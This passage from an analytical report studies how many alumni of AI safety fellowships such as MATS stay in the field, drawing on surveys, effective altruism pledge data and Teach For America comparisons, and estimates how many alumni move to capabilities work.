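| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
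| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| **All** | **647** | **80 (12.4%)** | **72 (11.1%)** |

The rows add up to 665 rather than 647, presumably because some people attended two of the nine fellowships. 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, including programs outside the nine such as SPAR. Of these, 80 had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so about 13 must have done both.

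Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship, since he had chosen programs that should lead to a job. The share varies a lot between programs. Allowing for sample size, it could plausibly be from 13% to 30% at ERA and from 4% to 11% at MATS, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Twice as many ERA alumni did another fellowship afterwards as before, while at MATS it was the other way round. Clay concluded that ERA may be an earlier-stage program that feeds the others. He found 13 links between ERA and GovAI, as many as between MATS and SPAR. These counts are rough, though, as he also found nine links between GovAI and IAPS when only four of the 12 IAPS alumni had done any other fellowship.

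The 11.1% probably understates how many people will eventually do another fellowship. Recent alumni have had little time to start one, and Clay noted that people are less likely to list less competitive programs on LinkedIn. A MATS extension is also a temporary post but presumably doesn't count as another fellowship, so the low figure for MATS doesn't show that its alumni settle into permanent posts sooner.

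### An ordinary step in a career change

One reader of Clay's post saw nothing wrong with repeat fellowships. If fellowships are meant to pay for a career change and provide a mentor, some people will need about three months, others about six, and some will make the change later or not at all. Kidd similarly wrote that training a researcher often requires an apprenticeship. People in other research fields spend years in temporary posts before getting a permanent one.

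*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (Kairos and Constellation, 2026) describes a common route from a BlueDot course through ARENA (a technical training program), then SPAR and MATS, to a junior research job. People on this route do several programs before their first job, so doing several is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

Clay's data mostly fit this account. Only about 2% of alumni had done fellowships both before and after the one Clay looked at, and many more would have if people were repeatedly moving from one fellowship to another. Nearly nine in ten had done no further fellowship by the time he looked. Repeat fellowships alone therefore don't show that the 80% are mostly people moving between short posts. Extensions and grants, which Clay did not count, are stronger evidence of such moves.

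### Eighteen people after an extension

About three-quarters of MATS fellows now continue into the extension, which starts roughly two weeks after the main program. A fellow whose extension lasts six to twelve months can spend nine to fifteen months in the field before any employer hires them.

MATS has published what fellows did afterward for only one group, those in the extension that followed its winter 2023–24 program and ran from April to July 2024. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Of 50 applicants, 36 were accepted. For the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, MATS contacted these 36 about five months after the extension, and 18 replied. The headcounts below are calculated from the retrospective's percentages.

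| Situation in December 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Post at an established organisation | 3 | 17% |
| Co-founder of a new safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |
| Unemployed | 3 | 17% |

The three at established organisations were probably not all doing safety work. The retrospective's summary lists only 6%, or one person, at technical safety organisations, and another respondent had taken a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab.

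MATS counted 15 of the 18 (83%) as doing at least some safety work, close to the 80% that MATS and Clay report for much larger groups. Only two had joined or founded a technical safety organisation. The largest share were independent researchers living on grants or savings, and the four PhD students had a few years of security but would have to look for work again afterwards. A group can therefore have a retention rate of about 80% even if few of its members have a lasting job in the field.

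Eighteen people are too few to say how common this is. The unemployed share could plausibly be from 6% to 39%, even if the 18 were a random half of the group. Five months is also a short time to find a research job. The field has grown since 2024 and MATS now pays for the extension, so a newer cohort may have done better.

Of the 16 extension fellows who answered an earlier survey towards the end of the extension, most worried about how few AI safety jobs there were and whether they had enough experience for them. Most of those considering independent research were concerned about its stability. A few wondered whether their best realistic option was to do MATS again.

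Grants were also common among older alumni in the 2025 survey. In an analysis of MATS data, 18 of the 20 respondents whose last program fell between summer 2023 and mid-2024 had received funding after MATS. The table containing this figure has mistakes elsewhere, so this is only weak evidence.

### More fellows than junior posts

Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the fellowship total, which covers 20 programs, includes part-time ones such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR and may count people twice if they do two fellowships in a year. The total also relies partly on extrapolation from data that ended in late 2024.

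The field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. Another year at that rate would add about 440 posts to the existing 1,100, and replacing one in ten current staff would open another 110. If only 1,000 of the fellows wanted a full-time job straight after their fellowship, by this rough estimate about 450 would not find one, even if every vacancy went to a fellow.

There could be enough openings for fellows if the field is much larger than 1,100 people. Kairos and Constellation refer to "a few thousand researchers". With 3,000 people, the same growth and turnover would produce about 1,500 openings, enough for all 1,000 fellows. Without a better count of people and vacancies, nobody can say whether the field has too few posts.

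The shortage of junior research posts is better documented, and MATS heard several causes for it in its 2025 interviews. Senior supervisors are scarce, so employers prefer candidates who can work almost alone. Frontier labs mostly use their own engineers to fill jobs building safety measures into products. Some larger organisations could have taken on more people but could not get the headcount approved. Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. Even 1,500 vacancies might therefore leave many fellows without a job.

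Meanwhile, other jobs stay unfilled. Kairos and Constellation found that an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a program manager or a similar role may attract hundreds of applications but at most five people who meet the basic requirements. Fellows without a research job could take one of these roles, but Kairos and Constellation say that alumni of research fellowships rarely do. Clay had argued in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, a post from August 2025, that nearly all of the fellowships select for research talent, which leads newcomers to think research is the only way in. Some of the people who leave because they can't find a job may therefore have been unable to find a research job, rather than any job in the field.

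Employers' caution also increases demand for temporary posts. An extension or a second fellowship gives employers more time to judge a candidate if they find three months too short, but it puts the candidate in another fixed-term post.

### How the end of a contract becomes an exit

When a grant or fellowship ends, its holder has to find another position in the field or leave it. Suppose 90% of holders find another position each time and nobody leaves at any other point. The 90% is invented, but the example illustrates how much the length of a post matters.

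| Length of each post | New posts needed within three years | Still in the field after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 | 39% |
| 6 months | 6 | 53% |
| 12 months | 3 | 73% |
| 24 months | 1 | 90% |

If the odds were the same at every renewal, people on four-month posts would be far more likely to have left the field after three years than people on two-year posts, since they face more renewals. The real gap would be smaller, because people who have won several grants usually find the next one easier to get, and some move into permanent jobs. Kidd has said that MATS wants to start a residency of one to two years, which would mean its fellows have to look for a new post less often.

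A fellow with a family or a mortgage may leave for an ordinary software job before their grant ends rather than risk a gap in income. Visas also limit how long some fellows can stay. MATS notes that foreign researchers can usually stay in the United States for only three months, but can get up to six months in London for independent research.

Others give up after repeated failures. The alumnus who told MATS about years of applications and the stress of short grants had also begun to doubt that they would do much good in a safety post. Researchers who asked this person why they left might record stress, personal constraints or doubts about impact, even though a lack of stable posts contributed to at least some of these. A lack of stable posts can also cause burnout, so the two are hard to separate as reasons for leaving.

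Someone who leaves the field straight after a contract may have reasons other than a lack of posts. MATS said its unemployed alumni had struggled partly because there were fewer safety positions than interested researchers, but it also mentioned weak backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into a job, and insufficient skills or experience. Someone without the skills might have left even if there had been plenty of jobs.

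To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the start and end dates of every post alumni held, and whether each was a grant, a fellowship or a salaried job. If a shortage of posts drives people out, exits should be most common in the months after funding ends. Clay's profiles may contain many of these dates, although people often omit gaps from their LinkedIn history. Simply comparing salaried staff with people on grants would not be enough, since employers may have hired the people most likely to stay anyway.

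A fairer comparison would follow people who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant or extension. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a large difference in how many are still in the field two years later would suggest that funding keeps people there. MATS turned down only 14 applicants for its spring 2024 extension, which is too few for this test, but several cohorts together might be enough. EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for many of those extensions, and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund. If grants become harder to get during the change, someone could check whether independent researchers leave in greater numbers than in earlier years.

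An easier way to find out whether people left for lack of a post is to ask whether they had an offer of safety work when they left. Someone who had spent six months applying without an offer probably left for that reason, while someone who turned down a two-year post to join a bank did not. The published data on MATS, AI Safety Camp and the nine fellowships don't include this information.

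## Groups followed for five years or more

No AI safety program has published a retention rate for a cohort five years after it finished. The closest evidence comes from the effective altruism community, where many safety programs have found their participants. Its members have made several estimates of how many people leave, mostly from small samples of people they knew. Researchers in other fields have followed larger groups more carefully, including American graduates who signed up to teach in poor schools for two years.

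### Todd's review of 2020

In 2020 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, collected the dropout estimates he could find and added some of his own. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped pursuing careers it considers high-impact. Someone who moved from AI safety to global health would still count as staying.

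| Group | People | Followed for | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at a 2014 retreat | 69 | 6 years | 10 (14%) |
| Staff at the retreat | 14 | 6 years | 0 |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 (4%) |
| Savoie's contacts, more committed | 16 | 5 years | About 2 (13%), with 5 more less committed |
| Savoie's contacts, less committed | 22 | 5 years | 14 (64%) no longer at their earlier level |
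| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 years | 3 (18%), with 2 more less involved |
| 80,000 Hours' top career changes | About 27 | About 2 years | 0 |

Todd put most weight on the 2014 retreat held by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support organisation. He had the original attendance list, so he did not need to remember who had been keen six years earlier. He and his colleagues counted people as still involved if they were doing at least as much as giving 10% of their income to charity. By that rule, someone who had planned a whole career in the movement but ended up only donating 10% had stayed. Todd thought somewhat more than ten people had become less involved, but he did not count them.

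Nearly everyone who left was on the edge of the community. Assuming no one was both staff and speaker, nine of the other 31 attendees (29%) dropped out. The figures for the inner group are uncertain because the group was so small. Even if each staff member had a one in six chance of leaving, there would be about an 8% chance that all 14 stayed.

Joey Savoie's result looks much worse. He checked on 38 people about five years after meeting them in his first year in the movement. He had sorted them by how much the movement shaped their lives, using donation percentages as shorthand. The "50%" group made most of their major decisions around it, and the "10%" group gave it some weight. Nine of the 16 people in the 50% group and eight of the 22 in the 10% group were still at the same level, or 45% overall.

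However, Savoie counted any large fall in commitment as a loss. He recalled that about three-quarters of those who left the "50%" group had moved down to the "10%" group, so only about two of the 16 had left altogether. The group's loss is therefore 44% or 13%, depending on whether partial withdrawal counts. Savoie also left out people he had lost touch with. He expected this to understate the losses, because he tends to drift apart from friends who leave the movement.

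The Centre's 2011 team was made up of 17 students and volunteers, some of whom worked a few hours a week for a year. An anonymous commenter estimated in 2018 that about four of them had dropped out, and Todd counted three in 2020. Other commenters said one member seemed to have drifted away between the two counts and another seemed to have come back. A private analysis of early staff at another organisation found that about 14% had dropped out over six years.

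The last group consists of people whose career changes 80,000 Hours rated as its greatest successes. None had left, but they had been in the group for only two years on average, and Todd acknowledged that people may be unlikely to leave so soon after changing jobs. 80,000 Hours also chose the people and judged whether they had dropped out.

Todd then used his judgement to estimate how many people at each level of engagement would become much less involved within five years. The last column gives his figures as annual exit rates, assuming a constant rate.

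| Level of engagement | Less involved or gone after 5 years | Equivalent annual exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and with many social ties to the community (about 500 people) | 10% | 2.1% |
| Among the 2,000 most engaged | 20% | 4.4% |
| Keen, but without many social ties | 30% | 6.9% |
| Has pledged to give 10% of income, otherwise not involved | 40% | 9.7% |

A later check by the Centre supports the 20% figure, though it covered only one year. The Centre started with 129 people who had said on their applications to a 2020 conference that they worked for an effective altruism organisation. Software, matching mostly on email addresses, found signs of 70% of them in the Centre's records for 2021 or the latest community survey. A member of staff then looked up the other 39 by hand. Most were in the same job, had moved to a similar one, or were people the staff member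 knew to be involved. Only six seemed to have left, which is an annual exit rate of 4.7%. The software alone would have suggested 30%.

### Three answers from the EA Survey

The EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for the whole community, reaches many more people than Todd's samples, including some who are barely involved. Its analysts estimated the share of people who remain after four to five years in three ways, and got about 16%, 60% and 74%.

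The 16% comes from matching email addresses between surveys. Of the people who gave an address in 2015, 16% appeared with the same one in 2017 and 15% in 2018. Those gaps are two and three years, so the analysts were wrong to label this figure as four to five years. The method also fails over a single year. Only 27% of those who gave an address in 2017 reappeared in 2018, but almost three-quarters of the community is unlikely to have left in twelve months. Many had presumably changed address, declined to give one or skipped the survey.

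The analysts got the 60% by comparing survey totals, the method they trusted most. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and 885 people who took it in 2018 said they had joined in 2014 or earlier. Dividing 885 by 1,500 gives 59%, but some of the 885 may not have taken the 2014 survey. If 200 of them had joined by 2014 but missed that year's survey, only 685 of the original 1,500 reappeared, or 46%. On the other hand, the method counts anyone who was still active in 2018 but didn't take that year's survey as having left. The first error makes retention look too high and the second makes it look too low, and we can't tell from the totals which is larger.

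The 74% is calculated from a 2014 estimate by Giving What We Can, not from the survey. The organization, which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to charity until they retire, estimated that 5.8% of its members stopped giving each year. If 94.2% keep giving each year, 74% are left after five years. This assumes that a rate observed over one year holds for the next four.

### Ten years of pledge records

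Giving What We Can now has enough data to replace that assumption. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, counted the share of pledgers who recorded a donation in each year after pledging, using people who pledged between 2013 and 2023. He fitted this curve, where *t* is the number of years since the pledge:

P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52^t

In the first year, when *t* is 0, 59.4% of pledgers record a donation. The curve never falls below 27.8%, and the part above that level shrinks by 48% each year. The formula gives the values in the table.

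| Years since the pledge | Share recording a donation | Fall since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | – |
| 1 | 44% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 18% |
| 3 | 32% | 11% |
| 4 | 30% | 7% |
| 5 | 29% | 4% |

Pledgers' donation records are the closest thing to a full retention curve for any part of the effective altruism community. After five years, 29% of pledgers were recording donations, well below 74%. The fall was steepest at the start, so a single annual rate would describe it badly.

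Pledgers may give without recording their donations, since the pledge does not require them to. When Kaufman (2023) charted earlier data in *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, several pledgers commented that they gave without reporting, including one who had kept the pledge for ten years. Newer pledgers often give through the charity's own website, which records donations automatically, so they appear to have stopped if they later give some other way. However, Whitfield's team surveyed pledgers who recorded nothing and found little sign that most of them were giving.

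Another error makes retention look too high. Some people record a recurring donation and later stop paying it, but the entry continues unless they cancel it. Whitfield thought correcting this would lower the long-term floor.

The charity's previous evaluation had found that average donations per pledger held steady or even rose over time. This average hid attrition because larger gifts from those who stayed made up for those who left. Whitfield revealed the attrition by separating how many people gave from how much each gave.

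### Why exits slow down

Kaufman's charts have the same shape as Whitfield's curve, with a sharp early drop followed by losses of roughly 2% to 6% a year. Todd also expected exits to slow, because people involved for ten years have had time to make friends and find colleagues in the community, and because dropping out in his samples was concentrated among newer members and in the earlier years. He guessed that the exit rate in years five to ten would be 50% to 75% of the rate in the first five.

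For the most engaged group, he illustrated this with losses of 10% in the first five years, 7% in the next five and 15% over the following twenty. Those losses would leave about 71% still involved after thirty years (0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85). He had no data beyond ten years, and most members were then under 35. He thought children, mortgages and middle age might cause a later wave of exits, although he hadn't seen one among the parents he knew.

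A cohort's exit rate can fall even if no one becomes more attached to the field. Suppose that half of a cohort has a constant 30% chance of leaving each year and the other half has a constant 3% chance. The exit rate for the whole cohort is 16.5% in the first year but only about 9% in the fifth, because by then most of the people who remain are from the half with the 3% chance. The published data don't show how much of the slowdown comes from this sorting and how much from growing attachment. If sorting explains most of it, a program that pays people to stay for two more years may only postpone their exit. Whatever its cause, the slowdown affects how many years of work a program can expect from each alumnus.

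### After FTX

Todd assumed in his estimates that the movement would continue in roughly its existing form. He warned that exits might be concentrated around scandals, and that the movement had not yet had a major one. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and its best-known public supporter.

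The evidence since then comes mostly from people who stayed, because anyone who left in disgust was unlikely to answer the surveys. In the 2022 EA Survey, 84% of respondents thought they were likely to be involved in three years' time, and in 2024, 86% did. Average satisfaction with the community fell from 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 to 7.11 in 2024, which could be chance. A separate survey about the collapse found that 4.3% had stopped working on effective altruism projects and 2.5% had stopped donating.

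Whitfield's records run past 2022, but he grouped them by years since the pledge, which would hide a drop in a single calendar year. He found that new pledges came in about 40% more slowly in 2023–24 than in 2020–22, and attributed part of this to slower growth in the wider movement. The slowdown in new pledges doesn't show whether existing members left.

Nobody appears to have followed up on the 69 people from the 2014 retreat. Their names are on a list, and most should be easy to find, so a second search could show how many left the field after the collapse.

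### Vegetarians and a common mistake

*Retention in EA*, a post researched in one day, compared Todd's 20% with dropout from other movements. For vegetarianism, it used an Animal Charity Evaluators estimate that the average vegetarian stays vegetarian for 3.9 to 7.2 years. The post originally converted this to a five-year dropout rate of 14% to 26%, which would mean vegetarians drop out at about the same rate as Todd's 2,000 most engaged people.

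The 14% to 26% are annual rates. If the same share of people leaves every year, the average stay in years is one divided by that share. An average of 3.9 years therefore means that 26% leave each year (1 ÷ 3.9), and an average of 7.2 years means 14%. To get the five-year rate, work out how many remain after five rounds of leaving:

| Average stay | Annual exit rate | Still vegetarian after 5 years | Five-year dropout |
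|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 years | 25.6% | 0.744^5 = 23% | 77% |
| 7.2 years | 13.9% | 0.861^5 = 47% | 53% |

A reader pointed out that if only 14% to 26% dropped out in five years, more than half would still be vegetarian after ten, which does not fit an average of 3.9 to 7.2 years. The author corrected the text to 53–77%, but the summary table still has the old figures, and the conclusion that effective altruism keeps people about as well as vegetarianism does, or slightly worse, still relies on them. With the corrected range, Todd's group has a much lower dropout rate than vegetarians. By Whitfield's later count, pledgers drop out at about the same rate as vegetarians.

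Even a five-year dropout rate of 53–77% may be too low, because it assumes that people leave at a constant rate. Suppose that 90 of 100 people give up after one year and the other ten continue for forty. The average stay is 4.9 years, from which the formula gives a five-year dropout rate of 68%, but the true rate is 90%. Another reader pointed out that the estimate for vegetarians is probably skewed in this way, because former vegetarians lasted a short time and current ones are expected to last for decades.

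The post also covered young people in Southern Baptist churches. Among the most engaged teenagers, 42% no longer reported high involvement when surveyed as young adults, but only 8% had fallen below moderate involvement. The author used the 42% figure, while a reader preferred the 8% figure, which is closer to Todd's definition. Neither is very reliable, because the researchers found respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, and people who leave a church are less likely to follow those.

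The most useful comparison is with Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign in which volunteers, mostly students, worked for civil rights despite the threat of violence. About twenty years later, 48% of the volunteers were active in some social movement, compared with 33% of people who had applied but withdrew before it began. The gap can't all be attributed to taking part, since those who withdrew may have been less committed already. The published follow-ups of MATS, AI Safety Camp and the nine fellowships don't have even this kind of comparison group.

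### Teachers who signed up for two years

Teach For America recruits high-achieving graduates, gives them a few weeks of training and places them in schools in poor areas for two years. Like an AI safety fellowship, it is selective, attracts people committed to a cause, and offers a quick way into a field that many of them would not otherwise have entered. In early 2007, Morgaen Donaldson surveyed everyone who had joined in 2000, 2001 or 2002, four to six years after they had started. Of the 3,283 people she contacted, 2,029 replied (62%).

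She published the results in her 2008 thesis, *Teach For America Teachers’ Careers*, and then with her supervisor in a peer-reviewed article, Donaldson and Johnson's *The Price of Misassignment* (2010). Some of the teachers had been in the profession for only four years when they answered, so she could not know whether they would reach a sixth. Excluding them would have lost information, and counting them as permanent stayers would have been wrong, so she used survival analysis, which estimates a separate exit rate for each year and counts each teacher for as many years as the survey covers.

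The annual exit rate peaked at 35% in the second year, when the commitment ended. The other rates below are calculated from that peak and from the retention rates that *TFA Teachers* (Donaldson and Johnson, 2011) reported for a wider audience.

| End of year | Still teaching | Annual exit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 93% | About 7% |
| 2 | 60.5% | 35% |
| 4 | 35.5% | About 23% in years 3 and 4 |
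| 5 | 27.8% | About 22% |

Exits slowed after the second year but stayed above 20% a year, rather than leveling off as they did in the pledge records. Donaldson and Johnson cited an estimate that about half of all new American teachers were still teaching after five years. It is unclear whether 27.8% is bad for schools this difficult, because Donaldson and Johnson had no good national data on other teachers in similar schools.

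The retention rate also depends on how staying is defined. By the fifth year, 14.8% were still at their original school, about half the share still in the profession. Teach For America reported from its own surveys that 60% of its alumni remained in education, a broader category that includes school leaders and policy staff. Donaldson recorded only each person's first resignation, and 10.7% of those who had left teaching were back in a classroom when she surveyed them.

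People's original plans made a large difference to how long they taught. About 57% remembered intending, when they applied, to teach for two years or less. Of those who had majored in education, 71% taught for more than four years, twice the share for the whole group. Respondents were recalling their intentions up to seven years later, so some may have adjusted their memories to fit what they did, but college majors are harder to misremember and support the same conclusion.

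First-year retention can be misleading. *Teach For America's Fast Path to the Classroom Accelerates Performance* (Virginia Lovison, Education Next, 2024) compared 308 of the program's teachers in New York City with about 40,000 others at similar schools between 2012 and 2019. The program's teachers were more likely to return for a second year (88% against 82%) but less likely to teach for five years or more (25% against 43%). The data excluded charter schools, so teachers who moved to one may have counted as leaving, but that is unlikely to account for the whole reversal.

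### What carries over to AI safety

The teachers' exits are probably a better guide to when MATS fellows will leave than to how many will. More than half of the teachers had planned to leave, whereas most MATS fellows hope to stay. But both programs keep people in place for a fixed period. A follow-up done before a fellow's stipend and extension run out mostly reflects the funding, just as a check on teachers after one year mostly reflected their two-year commitment.

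Donaldson's method would need changing to study alumni of AI safety programs. She excluded layoffs, dismissals and compulsory transfers in order to study the choices teachers made, and American schools usually had vacancies for those who wanted to continue. A safety researcher whose grant ends and who finds no other post has not chosen to leave in the same sense, and excluding such cases would hide what may be one of the main reasons people leave. Her finding on science teachers may still be relevant. Those with science degrees were more likely to resign than those without, possibly because they had better-paid alternatives, which machine learning researchers also have.

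Todd's figures probably understate how many people leave AI safety. He would count a safety researcher who moved to biosecurity as having stayed, along with one who joined a frontier lab's pretraining team but still took part in the community. His groups with the highest retention were also small circles of people who knew one another well. In a field of more than a thousand people, many of whom came through online courses, a larger share will have few such ties.

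MATS already seems to lose a larger share of its people than Todd's group of the 2,000 most engaged. Losing 4.4% a year, Todd's group would keep about 91% of its members after two years. MATS counted 80% of its pre-2025 alumni as working in AI safety, and most of them had finished no more than two or three years earlier. Part of the gap exists because Todd started with people who were already established, while MATS also counts alumni who never found a safety job.

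## Alumni who move to capabilities work

Alumni who move to capabilities work may hasten the risks that their program exists to reduce, and the safety field also loses their work. A few such moves could therefore matter more than all the other departures. Published estimates of the share of alumni who make this move range from 1.4% to about 10%.

### Four estimates on one scale

The lowest figure comes from the 2024 survey by MATS, in which one of 72 respondents (1.4%) chose "Working/interning on AI capabilities" as their current work. MATS originally listed five such alumni but later cut the list to three, because two had finished the program too late to be included in the analysis. The three include the two late replies mentioned earlier. One of the three gave their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic", which is clearly capabilities work. The others were the person who did both alignment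 and pretraining at Anthropic and the one working on safety-related startups at an incubator. MATS did not say which of the three is the respondent counted in the 1.4%.

One person is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Even if the 72 had been a random sample, the true share could have been as high as 7.5%. Adding the two late replies gives 3 of 74, or 4%, but that total leaves out the other late replies.

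Clay gave a higher figure in reply to a reader of his post on the nine fellowships. He estimated that 4.5% of the 647 alumni, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs in the summer of 2025, not counting anyone explicitly on a safety team. This definition would include a lab's recruiters and lawyers, and any safety researcher whose LinkedIn profile doesn't name their team. It would miss people who do capabilities work at startups, chip companies or universities.

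The highest figure, about 10%, is based on a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The commenter, who apparently works at MATS since they refer to "our alumni", wrote that MATS's long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, as MATS reports, that ratio implies that about 10% work in capabilities. The comment defines neither category, and MATS does not appear to have published the data.

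| Estimate | What counts as capabilities work | Share of alumni | Alumni in safety for each one in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 72 respondents | The respondent's own choice of category | 1.4% | 56 |
| The same survey with two late replies | The respondent's own choice of category | 4% | 19 |
| Clay, 647 alumni of nine fellowships | A job at a frontier lab outside an explicit safety team | 4.5% | About 18 |
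| MATS comment, 2026 | Not stated | About 10% | 8 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two MATS figures, 56 to 1 and 8 to 1. If 10% of alumni had been in capabilities work in 2024, a random sample of 72 would include no more than one of them about once in 200 tries. But the 72 were the alumni who answered, out of 156 surveyed, and people in capabilities jobs may have been reluctant to reply. If 10% of all 156 were in capabilities work, about 15 of the 84 who did not answer would have been in those jobs. More alumni may also have moved since 2024, or MATS may now count borderline jobs differently.

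Clay's 4.5% and the 10% for MATS could both be right. If 10% of the 218 MATS alumni in his dataset moved to capabilities work, that would be 22 people, leaving about eight among the 429 alumni of the other fellowships, or 2%. Several of those fellowships train people for policy or journalism, so a much lower share there would not be surprising. Clay has not published a breakdown by fellowship, which would show whether both figures are right.

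The 10% would also make up more than half of the MATS alumni with jobs outside AI safety, who are about 18% of all alumni by Kidd's figures.

### Pay and access to the best models

Kidd guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab earned around $350,000 a year in early 2026. He thought mid-level staff probably made over $1 million, though he had no private data. From memory, he said FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, paid its research scientists somewhere between $100,000 and $170,000. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, offered more than $300,000 for most roles.

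Nonprofit pay is less uncertain, because American charities have to report what they pay their senior and best-paid staff. Kidd (2025) used these tax filings in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* and found that the most common pay at AI safety and effective altruism organisations was about $178,000 in 2023. The filings leave out many people who earn less than $100,000, though he thought this had little effect on the medians.

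According to Kidd, labs pay their safety teams at the same rates as everyone else, so the large pay gap is between nonprofits and labs. Higher pay can therefore draw alumni from nonprofits to labs, but it gives them little reason to leave a lab's safety team for pretraining. It may still be a reason for alumni who can't get onto a safety team to take capabilities jobs at labs.

MATS has tried to avoid recruiting people who are mainly interested in money. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) wrote that MATS grants were well below what the median fellow could earn in an industry internship, and that the application required serious engagement with safety questions. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. But giving up pay for a few months is much easier than doing so for a career. One respondent who was about to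 join an alignment team at Anthropic listed savings and contributing directly to safety among their reasons.

MATS also relied on recruiting people who already cared about the risks. In 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth and on the safety community's forums and job boards. By January 2026 it had sponsored NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Wider advertising may bring in better engineers, but more of them may see a fellowship as a way into a lab.

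Some researchers believe that safety work has to happen where the most capable models are. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* summarises the argument that dangers such as deception may appear only in the largest models, in which case nobody can study them in small ones. It also quotes a 2023 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Altman called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, but added that safety had to progress faster relative to capabilities.

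Anyone who accepts this view could see a pretraining job as a contribution to safety, because it helps a careful lab stay at the frontier. Kidd accepts only part of it. He thinks interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, can make good progress with freely available models that lag behind the best, but that research on how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one requires newer models. He also thinks the companies stay at the frontier mainly to make money.

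### Skills that fit both kinds of job

The median MATS fellow in 2023 was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. The program gives fellows several months' practice in running experiments on language models, which is also useful on a capabilities team. Kidd argued that the program had not created many capabilities researchers, because most fellows would have worked in AI anyway.

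Safety teams also reject many people whom other teams might hire, partly because senior supervisors are scarce. Kidd said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that one manager in Anthropic's alignment group had 18. Managers with that many reports have to ask whether each new hire justifies the extra work. A rejected candidate can apply to another team at the same lab, and may tell themselves they will transfer to safety later.

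There is no published evidence on how often this happens. MATS published the job descriptions of its three capabilities alumni but not their reasons for taking the jobs, and people rarely give reasons on LinkedIn. Interviewing a few of Clay's 30 people would reveal more about motives than another survey of all alumni.

### When the job changes around the person

Some people stop doing safety work without choosing to, because their employer disbands their team. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had set up less than a year earlier to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. That October the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, whose head, Miles Brundage, left to work independently on AI policy. In 2026 it disbanded its smaller Mission Alignment team and gave the members other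 roles.

When Leike left OpenAI, he said publicly that it had put products ahead of safety. He stayed in the field and now co-leads alignment research at Anthropic.

Sutskever is harder to classify because he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build a superintelligent system and make it safe. Whether he is still in the safety field or has moved to capabilities work depends on the company's main aim, which outsiders can't easily determine because it publishes very little.

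People who stay at a lab after their team closes are harder to classify. Suppose a lab disbands a safety team of 20. Five members leave for safety jobs elsewhere, nine join another safety team at the lab, and six join product teams, where three continue to work mainly on safety. Clay's definition would count all six (30%) as working at a lab outside safety. Based on the work they do, only three (15%) have left safety, and none of them applied for a capabilities job.

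A lab could also merge its safety researchers into product teams without reducing its safety work. That would raise Clay's 4.5% figure too, so a future increase could reflect a reorganisation at one large employer rather than a change in what alumni want.

### The break-even argument

Programs that train safety researchers will inevitably train some capabilities researchers too. Whether a program does more good than harm depends on how many of each it produces and how much their work matters.

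Kidd estimated in 2023 that one more MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers did work with little bearing on the risks, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left because few people had worked on it. He concluded that MATS would do far more good than harm even if each cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely.

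The later figure of 8 to 1 suggests that it was not so unlikely. If about 10% of alumni go into capabilities, six of the 60 fellows from summer 2023 would have done so. But the person who reported the 8 to 1 ratio also raised the break-even estimate to about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though they said 10 "isn't crazy". They did not explain the increase.

To see what the argument requires, let *S* be the number of alumni in safety, *C* the number in capabilities, and *b* the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher offsets. The program does more good than harm if:

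b × S > C

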